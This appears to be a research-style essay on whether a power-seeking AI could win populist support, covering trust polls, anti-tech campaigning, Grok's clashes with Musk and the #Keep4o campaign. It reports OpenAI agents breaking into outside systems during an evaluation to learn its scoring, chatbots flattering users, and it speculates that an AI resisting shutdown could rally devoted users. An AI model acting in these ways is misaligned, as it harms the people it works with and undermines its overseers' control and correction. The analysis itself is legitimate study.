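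Heavy users of AI are more open to its use in government. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 36% of them expected it to make government services more effective and 24% expected the opposite, compared with 12% and 40% among people who hadn't used AI in the past month. People may come to trust AI by using it, or those who already trust it may use it more. Between October 2025 and April 2026, however, average net trust in AI brands fell from 12.1 to 8.5 even as chatbot use kept growing.

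Some of people's trust in chatbots may depend on the chatbots being agreeable. In CIP's surveys, 44.5% of people said talking to an AI had made them more certain of their beliefs, and only 4.8% said it had made them less certain. A chatbot that sought power would have to take sides on taxes, immigration and other issues, and would contradict some of the people who had liked its answers.

### Compared with politicians

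Low trust may not be much of an obstacle if people trust the alternatives even less. Pew's participants had about as little confidence in elected officials as in tech leaders. When Morning Consult asked who could be trusted to use AI responsibly, AI companies scored −14 and the federal government −28. GovTech's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?* reports a November 2025 survey in which 37% trusted AI searches to provide reliable information and 31% trusted information from the government.

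CIP's finding that 58% trust chatbots more than their representatives is a comparison of this kind, but it measures trust in general. CIP's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* gives a figure more relevant to political authority. Across three rounds between March and August 2025, 38% of participants trusted AI to make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives would.

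That is still far more than the one in ten Americans who would let AI make important decisions unsupervised. The samples account for some of the difference, and the alternatives to AI probably account for some too. CIP's participants compared AI with politicians, whom many of them disliked. The Rutgers participants decided whether an AI should have the final say over a loan or an operation, where the obvious alternatives were bank staff and doctors. Family doctors are one of only two groups that CIP's participants trusted more than chatbots. An AI might therefore do better as a rival to an unpopular legislature than as a replacement for professionals whom people know and respect.

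### A question that would separate the two readings

Polls that ask only about AI company leaders, such as YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026), can't show how people would react to an AI that sought power. More promisingly, YouGov (2026) asked in October 2026 how much Americans would trust a chatbot run by the federal government to answer questions about government services. Pollsters could change either the operator or the task in this question.

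Researchers could first ask people how far they trust the chatbot they use most to act in their interests, and then ask: "Suppose it wanted the power to decide how your city spends its money. Would you trust it more, less or about the same?" Among people who trust the chatbot now, most should answer "about the same" if their trust extends to politics, and many should answer "less" if they trust it only for everyday help.

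Half the participants could see the owner's name in both questions. The name might make little difference to the first answer but a large one to the second, which would mean that people overlook ownership until power is at stake. The existing trust gap would then be of very little use in predicting how an AI would fare in politics.

The survey should also measure populist attitudes, for example by asking whether the people, not politicians, should make the most important decisions. No survey since König's appears to have tested whether populists oppose AI in political decision-making.

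The closest recent evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg, who compared people with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs with everyone else. The better-off group preferred government regulation to self-regulation by technology firms more strongly than the rest did. This is surprising if people outside the corporate elite resent it most, though they may distrust governments too. People outside the elite also aren't necessarily populists, and participants chose who should regulate AI, not whether an AI should govern.

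## Campaign record: hostility to Silicon Valley on the populist left and right

Polls show that many Americans distrust AI companies, but politicians must decide whether attacking those companies will help them. Their speeches, bills and fundraising emails show whom they expect their supporters to resent. Left-wing populists count technology billionaires among the elite, while Republicans are divided on whether to do so.

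### Billionaires and AI in fundraising emails

*AI is the Democratic Party's Next Villain*, published in the newsletter Free Systems, measures some of this hostility in about 280,000 fundraising emails that candidates have sent since 2017. Campaigns constantly test these emails and keep the wording that gets people to open them and donate, so the emails are a good guide to what politicians think their keenest supporters want to hear. They are not a good guide to what other voters want.

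Some politicians don't send such emails, and the archive behind the analysis misses some who do, especially in earlier years. The method for sorting senders by party also makes mistakes. A slow rise in a phrase's use could partly reflect a change in whose emails the archive holds, though that is a less likely explanation for a sudden jump.

In 2017 and 2018, roughly 5% of Democratic emails mentioned billionaires. The share reached about 14% in 2019, when Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders were both seeking the presidential nomination, then fell back to 4% or 5% under Joe Biden. Technology executives sat in the front row at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and in the weeks that followed the share quadrupled. It peaked above 20% and has stayed around 15% since. Almost all the mentions are hostile. The party's left wing mentions billionaires most, but Hakeem Jeffries, the House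 Democratic leader, does so at a similar rate.

AI is still a minor subject by comparison. About 0.7% of Democratic emails in 2026 were substantively about it, triple the share a year earlier. Republican emails show a similar but slightly later rise. Nearly 40% of the Democrats in Congress who send these emails had mentioned AI at least once during the year. The most left-wing members bring it up more than ten times as often as centrists, and Warren does so in more than 7% of her emails.

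That left 73 Democratic emails about AI, few enough for the newsletter's author to read them all. The author then asked one of Anthropic's models to sort them by topic. Of these, 63 presented AI as a threat. The most common topic, at 26%, was AI as an instrument of money, oligarchy and corruption. Data centres and their energy costs came second, the Trump administration's use of AI third, and jobs only fourth, at 12%.

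The ranking is fragile because 26% of 73 is only 19 emails, so a few prolific senders could have changed the order. But it fits Brian Merchant's view that people see AI as an extension of an economic system they already thought unfair. Democratic candidates seem to have added AI to an existing complaint about billionaires, and haven't yet made a separate one.

### Sanders on who owns AI

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, makes the fullest version of that complaint. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt AI data centre construction. He said that "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" shouldn't make decisions that would reshape the economy and democracy. The halt would last until national rules ensured that AI was safe, that workers shared in the economic gains, and that data centres didn't raise electricity prices or harm communities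 (Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards.

Sanders talks about jobs in the same way. The Independent quotes him listing Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Peter Thiel, and asking whether they were "staying up nights worrying about working people". His argument gets stronger as AI improves, because more capable AI can replace more jobs and its owners stand to gain more. An AI that tried to win people over by showing how capable it was would therefore give Sanders more evidence.

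Sanders's announcement also quoted several of the people he was criticising. Musk had said he had "a lot of AI nightmares", and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had said they would support slowing down if others did too. He presented these remarks as admissions and gave the executives no credit for them.

Other progressives disagree with him about the remedy. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, rejects a moratorium and wants the government to "steer" AI, according to *‘Slow this thing down’*, an article on Sanders's Senate website.

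In September 2026 Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, also proposed banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Sanders again talked about oligarchs. Casar, in a statement from Sanders's Senate office, argued that AI models had become "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled", a concern that would apply equally if the public owned them.

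### Hawley on the common man

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, can sound a lot like Sanders. At the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, he predicted that machines would displace truckers and cashiers while the "tech barons" who built them grew richer and more powerful than anyone before. UnHerd (2025) quotes him warning of "a new kind of caste system".

Hawley's reasons are different, though. Much of the speech attacked transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits. He said it denied the worth of the common man, on which he thinks the American republic depends. Compact, a magazine that interviewed him in February 2026, describes his view of AI as above all Christian, concerned with individual dignity, the value of work and the family. He has held hearings on the dangers that chatbots pose to children, and The Blaze reports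 that he wants people to be able to sue companies that use AI to violate their rights.

However, Hawley wrote in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* that AI "is not inherently a blessing or a curse", because it is a tool that people can use well or badly. He objected to leaving that choice to "the venture capitalists and the engineers in Palo Alto" and preferred to listen to the people of Festus, Missouri, where voters had removed every council member up for re-election.

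If AI is a tool, Hawley's complaint is about who controls it, and a change of owner could resolve it. But if the common man's claim to rule himself depends on his being human, an AI couldn't speak for him no matter who owned it.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

Sanders and the right came together most visibly on 15 September 2026 at the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day event in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, organised it. The speakers included Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser and one of the country's best-known right-wing populists. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) also lists Hollywood actors, religious leaders, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots.

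Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie". Bannon spoke after him and said that Americans were "not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". Both men described the companies as an oligarchy.

Sanders and Bannon differed sharply over China. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reports that Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home. The plans conflict, since China would have less reason to sign a treaty if it were cut off.

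The left-wing speakers also drew criticism for sharing a platform with the right. Liz Shuler and Randi Weingarten, two prominent union leaders, appeared at the same event as Amy Kremer, an organiser of the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), published by a far-left party on the World Socialist Web Site, accused Sanders and the unions of joining hands with fascists. That criticism makes the speakers' appearance a more credible sign that they oppose the companies.

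A few days before the event, leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown. Trump dismissed their warnings as exaggerated, so on this question the executives were closer to Sanders than to the president. But in his speech, Sanders told AI executives to stop funding super PACs to defeat candidates who wanted strict rules. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections. He still saw the executives as elites even though they agreed with him about the pace of AI. Populists might see an AI the same way, even if it endorsed their policies.

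### How Republicans came to disagree about technology companies

Republican hostility to Silicon Valley began well before the current arguments about AI. In the Free Systems data, Republican email attacks on technology companies peaked around 2021, at almost the level of recent Democratic attacks on Musk. Most of these emails raised money by complaining that social media platforms censored conservative views. Around the time Musk took over Twitter, the libertarian magazine Reason observed that politicians in both parties wanted to repeal Section 230, the law that protects platforms from being sued over what their users post. Progressives hoped repeal would make platforms remove more posts, while Republicans wanted to punish platforms for removing too many.

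The subject faded from Republican emails over the next few years. Musk's purchase of Twitter probably removed part of the grievance, and by January 2025 several of the executives Republicans had once attacked were guests at Trump's inauguration. Republicans had resented the platforms' owners for the speech they restricted much more than for their wealth, so an owner could win them over by restricting less. An AI company might do the same by changing how its chatbot talks about politics. But Musk's alliance with Republicans led Democrats to start raising money by attacking him.

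Republicans now disagree about AI in particular. Trump has championed AI and data centres, and House Republicans tried to stop states from regulating the technology. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September 2026 that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. He thinks companies, not Congress, should police safety, and he sees them as the country's best hope against China. Bannon, who is also a nationalist of a sort, sees the companies as another power that Americans must bring under control.

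Hawley has tried to turn the argument into a choice between donors and workers. In January, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described him as betting that worries about children, jobs and the cost of living could turn Republicans against the industry, even though its influence in Washington was greater than ever. Later in the year, in a speech excerpted by the conservative think tank American Compass, he said Republicans could be "the party of the donor and the share price" or the party of workers, families and small towns. The party's leaders haven't followed him so far.

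Some Democrats worry that he will claim this issue before they do. Winsor (2026), in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, interviewed five Democratic strategists and pollsters, who all wanted their party to attack the industry harder. One of them, Alyssa Cass, said that there was no better way for a politician to show "that you are on the side of people instead of the powerful". Strategists like Cass have an interest in such fights, so her confidence doesn't prove that the approach works. But if she is right, human candidates will increasingly show their independence by attacking AI companies, and a corporate-built AI would be asking the same voters to trust it.

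### What AI money and AI messages did in the midterms

The congressional elections of November 2026 tested the influence of both the AI industry's money and the backlash against the industry. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future favors light regulation, and its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards.

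Leading the Future's largest outlay on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The nickname treated Graham as an extension of the industry whose money supported her, which applies the inheritance premise to a person.

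The two networks clashed most directly in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First, the network Anthropic supports, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear win for the industry's opponents of regulation. It wasn't much of a win for Anthropic's side either, since Bores lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much as its rival.

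White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side with crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with results by the following morning. This is weaker evidence about AI than it sounds, because crypto groups spent about $170 million of the $250 million, as White reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). Fairshake, the largest of these groups, put $58.6 million into three losing general election campaigns.

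The national result also makes the AI losses hard to interpret. Democrats won control of Congress, and most of the Republicans in close races who had help from either AI network lost. Many of them would probably have lost anyway. Still, the money didn't protect them, and Sam Altman had already said in October that AI spending on politics wasn't working. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the super PACs had begun changing their tactics before the vote because of hostility from both parties.

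Opposition to data centres did much better. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Stanciuc 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). In Texas, Democrats won the governorship and a Senate seat. The new senator, James Talarico, had called for an end to the state's tax exemption for data centres, and the new governor, Gina Hinojosa, had demanded a temporary halt to building them. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock 2026) quotes an El Paso organiser who said rural voters had understood that the people closing their schools were "also giving billions to data centers".

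That is a populist argument in Mudde's sense, but not everybody who voted against a data centre was thinking about oligarchs. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control among voters' concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years. Someone can vote against a data centre because of its noise and electricity use and still use ChatGPT. The measures show that hostility to the industry can win elections when people expect its growth to harm them directly. They are much weaker evidence of how voters would receive an AI as a political ally.

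### A German party and a technology billionaire

Populists elsewhere don't always treat technology billionaires as enemies. In December 2024 Musk, the richest man in the world, endorsed Alternative for Germany (AfD), a nationalist party that runs against the established parties and the European Union. The next month he hosted its co-leader, Alice Weidel, for a live conversation on his platform, X, and spoke by video at one of its rallies. AfD won 20.8% of the vote in February 2025, about double its previous share. It was already polling near that level before the endorsement, so Musk may have added little. But the party evidently didn't expect its supporters to mind his help.

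Piergiuseppe Fortunato, a United Nations economist, offers a possible explanation in Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026). Populist leaders see regulators, independent courts and international bodies as obstacles to what the people want, while technology companies see them as obstacles to growth. A European populist who thinks of the elite as officials in Brussels could therefore see an American company fighting those officials as being on his side. Fortunato argues from incentives and doesn't test the idea against election results.

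The alliance might not extend to AI or to every country. The blog *Artificial Debates* describes a British survey that identified a group of "Alarmed Populists", almost all of whom were worried about AI.

### When populists use the companies' tools

Populists who resent the companies still use their products. On 19 March 2026, six days before he announced his moratorium bill, Sanders released a nine-minute video in which he questioned Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. It told him that companies were collecting people's browsing history, location and purchases to build detailed profiles. When he asked whether there should be a moratorium on new data centres, Claude said there were tradeoffs and that strict data rules might work better. Sanders objected that AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to prevent such rules. Claude replied that he was "absolutely right", called its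 first answer naive and supported the moratorium.

The video had more than two million views within days. Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* (2026) argues that it proved nothing, because chatbots tend to agree with whoever questions them, a fault researchers call sycophancy. As a demonstration, Techdirt's writer told Claude that he wanted to show how silly the interview was, and Claude criticised Sanders's questions. From the right, RedState's *‘Old Man Yells at Claude’* (2026) mocked Sanders for treating a chatbot's answers like sworn testimony.

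Sanders's use of Claude was consistent with his views, since he objects to who controls AI and not to every use of it. The video probably appealed to his supporters because a company's own product seemed to be criticizing the industry. The criminal in Walster's experiment was persuasive for the same reason when he argued for stronger courts. But a questioner friendlier to the industry could probably have got the opposite answers from Claude. Sanders used Claude only as a witness and never suggested that it should have any power.

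On the right, nationalists have used AI to make characters who speak for their cause, which likewise leaves people in charge of the message.

### The answer an AI would face

If an AI claimed to oppose the elite, critics would object that billionaires own it. Politicians have made similar attacks for years, and about one in seven Democratic fundraising emails already mentions billionaires, so the argument would be familiar. *Artificial Debates* predicts that populists will dismiss any case for AI by calling whoever makes it a paid agent of the companies or a useful idiot. The first charge would be particularly hard for a corporate AI to rebut, because a company did pay for it.

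An AI under its owner's control looks like a tool of the oligarchs. It could try to escape that charge by breaking with its owner, but then it would look dangerous and face Casar's objection that nobody can properly control such systems. His opponents couldn't easily call this far-fetched, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases of their AI hacking into other companies' systems. Putting the AI under public control might answer both objections, but it would then belong to the government, which many populists also count as part of the elite.

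This hostility could fade, as it did among Republicans after 2021. They never turned their anger at social media into a clear set of policies. The Free Systems analysis suggests that parties may attack technology companies more when they don't hold the presidency, in which case Democrats could lose interest after winning the White House. But one earlier peak isn't much evidence of a cycle. Data centres also give people a more lasting grievance than content moderation did, because a platform can change its rules in a day, while residents who blame a data centre for their electricity bills will keep seeing both the building and the bills.

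For now, a corporate-built AI would probably meet the least resistance among Republicans who share Trump's view of the companies. But their own party holds the presidency, so the AI couldn't win them over with a general attack on the people in power. It would have to oppose a different elite, such as journalists, universities or the Democrats, as Trump does.

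## Deployed systems: chatbots seen as rebels against their owners

Some chatbots already have a reputation for defying the companies that run them. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has often publicly contradicted him, and thousands of people campaigned against OpenAI to keep its model GPT-4o available. Neither chatbot was seeking power. Both cases drew attention because they were unusual, and the people who posted about them were those who reacted most strongly. The cases can therefore show that people sometimes separate a chatbot from its owner, but not how often they do.

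### How xAI sold Grok

xAI has marketed Grok as an alternative to the mainstream media. It launched Grok 3 in February 2025 as a "maximally truth-seeking" AI, as Columbia Journalism Review reported. Musk also posted a screenshot of the model's opinion of a technology news site: "The Information, like most legacy media, is garbage." OpenAI and Perplexity had signed deals to license articles from news companies, but xAI had no formal relationships with publishers, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

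In this anti-establishment appeal, the elite are journalists. Musk, the richest man in the world, can make it without attacking himself, much as Trump could. It also doesn't require anyone to think Grok is independent of him. Customers who share his opinion of the press may count his ownership in Grok's favor.

Grok often agreed with the journalists, which was a problem for xAI. In June 2025 a user of X, Musk's social network, asked whether the political right or left had been more violent since 2016, and Grok answered that the right had. Gizmodo's *Elon Says He's Working to 'Fix' Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* reported that Musk said he was working to fix this. He accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". When another user asked whether it accepted that criticism, Grok replied that it didn't fully agree and that its analysis relied on "academic and think tank data, not media narratives",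 as quoted in Xataka On's *'Major Fail'*.

Grok was still doing this in 2026. In January an immigration agent killed a Minnesota woman, Renée Good, and Musk claimed that she had "tried to run people over". A user asked Grok whether video of the shooting supported Musk's claim. Mewayz reports that Grok's answer followed the consensus of mainstream news organisations and other chatbots.

In these exchanges Grok looked independent of Musk because it agreed with reporters and academics, whom many of his admirers count as the elite. Musk's critics could enjoy watching his own product correct him, but xAI's attacks on the media were aimed at a different audience. The charge of "parroting legacy media" also let his supporters see Grok as repeating what the other side had taught it rather than as independent.

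The reactions fit this division. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) says that several of Grok's answers had frustrated Musk and his supporters. Some journalists instead described a rebellion. Mediaite reported that Grok had repeatedly named Musk as a top spreader of misinformation and told users that he had tried to "tweak" its answers. It described the chatbot as defending itself. But a chatbot's account of its own training is poor evidence, and Grok draws on posts from X, where many people were already saying that Musk interfered with it.

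### What xAI changed

There is better evidence of interference in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot before users type anything. In February 2025 users noticed that the prompt told Grok to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI said that the line was added by a former OpenAI employee who hadn't absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. He said the company removed it as soon as people pointed it out, and he presented the episode as proof that publishing the prompt worked (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder (2025), in an update headed "Grok 3 rebels against Musk", noted that the same prompt also told Grok never to display it.

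In May, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. According to a Guardian report quoted by Carrigan (2025), it told users that its "creators at xAI" had instructed it to address the subject, and that this "conflicted with my design to provide evidence-based answers". xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" and promised to publish future changes to Grok's prompt, according to NBC News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update*.

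According to PolitiFact, Grok was given new instructions in July to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Within days it was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". When users objected, it answered with phrases such as "truth ain't always comfy".

That is the closest Grok has come to sounding like a populist rebel, and it happened just after xAI had told it to be less polite. Because the company had scripted the dissent, it is weak evidence of independence. Grok also had no standing of its own to lose, unlike the student politician in Hahl and colleagues' study. xAI withdrew many of the changes and released a new model, which Musk again called "maximally truth-seeking".

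But the owner's control was far from complete. A user replied to Musk's post announcing the July changes by asking Grok how many genders there are, and NBC News counted Grok's reply among the answers that appeared to contradict Musk. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* cites one analysis in which the next version, Grok 4, still scored as left-leaning, slightly more so than Claude, and a New York Times analysis which found that Grok had moved right on government and the economy but still leaned left on social questions. These results fit poorly with a Fortune (2025) commentator's view that Grok has always been further right than other chatbots. Different sets of questions could easily produce different rankings.

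Musk had also promised to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", and xAI has since produced an encyclopedia, Grokipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared it with Wikipedia and found that Grokipedia's articles on members of the US Congress and the British Parliament used a smaller share of high-quality sources and a larger share of poor ones. It also found that Grokipedia gave more prominence to alleged controversies in its entries on Keir Starmer and Pramila Jayapal, two politicians of the left. Those entries were chosen for close study because they differed so much from Wikipedia's, so they may not be typical.

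In Finke and Casper's comparison, xAI's models showed the strongest favouritism towards their maker. So a chatbot can contradict its owner in a few famous exchanges and still show the most favouritism towards it on average, though people who saw only screenshots of those exchanges would conclude the opposite.

### Who asks Grok to settle arguments

X users who doubt a post often reply "@grok is this true?" and get an answer within seconds. *Fact-check?* (2026) summarises research that counted about 1.56 million such requests in English to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Users who asked Grok leaned Republican, and those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. Since both bots answer on X, the platform's politics alone can't explain the difference. People may have chosen the bot whose owner or reputation suited them.

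The period covers all of the 2025 controversies, so a largely right-leaning group was using Grok to judge disputes in the same months that Musk was complaining about its bias. It isn't clear whether those users trusted it, since some tag the bot just to mock the person who posted. In a separate analysis of 169,137 exchanges, Grok's answers often reached only small audiences.

Three professional fact-checkers also rated 188 of the posts. Grok 3 agreed with a given fact-checker about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (57.9% versus 59.3% of the time), even though it was marketed as an antidote to them. This suggests that xAI's marketing attracted an anti-establishment audience although the product itself was not very anti-establishment.

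### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users of GPT-4o sided with the model against its maker, OpenAI. OpenAI launched it in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Protests began within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI had restored the model as an option. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 despite further protests.

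Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts during nine days of the first protest. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o as a friend, a comfort or a personality with a "soul". About 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users had named it, and one wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui".

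They were much harsher about the company. One compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" yanking away a child's plate, and another told Sam Altman that the decision felt cruel. Lai found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to talk about users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%). Among the 31 posts with the most coercive language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% did, though that sample is too small to rely on. Expressions of grief didn't rise in the same way.

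One post in Lai's collection asked people not to hate GPT-5 either, because "It's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy". The writer excused even the replacement, a new product that OpenAI was promoting. This is an extreme case of the trust gap, and it shows that a product does not always inherit its owner's standing.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the campaign until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. The largest theme, at 15.3% of interpretable posts, was OpenAI's handling of the dispute and whether users could trust the company. Experiences with the model followed at 14.9%. About 40% of the posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to the changes, and the table shows how often each reason appeared among them. A post could count towards two reasons.

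| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| The model's style and the quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11.4% |

Wu sorted the posts using GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The general findings agree with Lai's. Many campaigners objected to a company's power over its customers as well as to the loss of a companion.

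This has some of the ingredients of populism, with ordinary users on one side and an arrogant company on the other. But GPT-4o was the victim in that story, not the leader. It hadn't defied OpenAI, and none of the reasons in the table involves giving it authority. The campaigners wanted OpenAI to keep running it.

OpenAI and its staff also gave the campaigners something to resent. At the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. In November 2025 a member of its technical staff posted that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon", then deleted the post. In theory, hostility from its maker could make an AI look more independent, and here it was public and probably sincere. But neither study measured whether the hostility won GPT-4o any new supporters, and most of the people posting were already attached to it.

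Users may have been attached to GPT-4o partly because it was so agreeable, since a chatbot that takes a user's side in every conversation can seem to be on their side in general. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes that critics had called a version of the model borderline sycophantic, and that users disliked the new model's colder personality. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 for excessive flattery.

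### How many people that was

When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The Argument puts ChatGPT's weekly audience at roughly 900 million people. That share of the weekly audience would be about 900,000 people, though the daily number was presumably lower. The share may understate the model's appeal, since users had to select it manually once GPT-5 was the default.

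The 6,270 accounts that Wu found amount to about seven for every million weekly users. The hashtag count excludes people who complained elsewhere, but even a hundred times as many accounts would be fewer than one user in a thousand. Nobody knows much about the account holders' age, income or politics, because Wu chose not to infer anything about individuals. Lai's posts show only that they included students, people in creative work and paying subscribers.

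A group this small would be irrelevant in a national election, but it was large enough to make one of the world's most valuable companies reverse a decision within days, when that decision was easy to reverse. A misaligned AI trying to avoid being switched off might not need to win over the public if a few thousand devoted users would fight for it. GPT-4o acquired such users without making any claim about elites. The second protest was larger, however, and OpenAI went ahead anyway.

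### Agents that acted against their makers' wishes

GPT-4o's admirers were defending a model that had helped them. In 2026 several AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, did things their makers clearly didn't want. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. This gave people a chance to admire an AI for escaping corporate control, if they were inclined to.

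The public argument that followed was mostly about danger. Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* describes a "roiling public debate" over the risks of "rogue, uncontrollable" agents. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026). After another OpenAI agent breached an Australian health data portal, Australia's prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, 2026).

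Officials and commentators have their own reasons to stress danger, and their statements are no substitute for a poll. Some people online may well have cheered the agents on. But the lawsuit shows that an AI's disobedience does little to separate it from its owner. California treated the agents' behaviour as OpenAI's failure, even though OpenAI hadn't wanted it.

The agents also had no cause that anyone could share. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Opinion might have been more divided if a break-in had exposed, for example, a company's secret plans to cut jobs, but none of these incidents tests that possibility.

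The agents were far more independent of their maker than GPT-4o was, but they attracted much less visible affection. People defended GPT-4o because it had helped them or kept them company for months. The difference is only suggestive, but Thaksin had also helped his voters before he openly attacked the elite.

### Do chatbots sound like the establishment?

Grok's habit of agreeing with academics and journalists may not be peculiar to Grok. The philosopher Dan Williams argues in his essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, which Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* dates to 3 March 2026, that social media moved influence away from experts and towards the public. Chatbots, he thinks, are "a technocratising force" that will "shift influence back towards expert opinion", in a passage quoted by Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*

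Williams gives several reasons. AI companies compete to offer accurate and intelligent systems, which pushes the systems' answers towards the evidence. A chatbot can draw on enormous knowledge to address one person's doubts, and it can patiently answer follow-up questions. It also delivers expert opinion without the condescension that people often hear from human experts. The Argument adds that newspapers and academic publishers make up a far larger share of the training text than of the internet, and that companies then train their models to follow mainstream expert opinion.

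Hvylya quotes him as saying that this would affect politics only "at the margin", and that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would probably do much more to reduce right-wing populism.

The tests so far give him partial support. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch used tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and political beliefs to examine how the most popular chatbots handle political conversations. The chatbots differed in some ways, but all of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Because this was a simulation, it is better evidence of what chatbots tend to say than of what real people come to believe.

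*DeliberationBench* (2026) did use real people. It compared the effect of talking to a chatbot with that of deliberative polls, in which citizens study and discuss an issue before giving their opinions. The two shifted opinion in similar ways, and 44% of participants who discussed American political issues with the chatbot said it had changed their views. But the deliberative polls also brought the parties closer together, while the chatbot conversations showed no sign of doing so. Chatbots may therefore move people towards better-informed views without producing the convergence one would expect from Williams's argument.

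*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) is less favourable to Williams's argument. After ChatGPT's release, liberal users of one online platform wrote more liberal comments and conservative users wrote more conservative ones, although hostility between the groups fell. Comments written with AI help also tended to shift towards the politics of whatever they were replying to. These users wanted help expressing a view, whereas Williams is mainly concerned with people who ask a chatbot what is true. Both uses are common, so his argument probably covers only part of how chatbots affect opinion. Kotran (2026) leaves open the question in the title of *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*

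If Williams is even roughly right, a chatbot that attacked experts would contradict most of its own answers. Opponents could find the contradictions by asking it about vaccines or climate change. Retraining could remove some of them, but xAI's attempts either had limited effects or went badly wrong. An AI that attacked billionaires would contradict itself less, since plenty of economists also criticise concentrated wealth, but it would be more open to the objection about who owns it.

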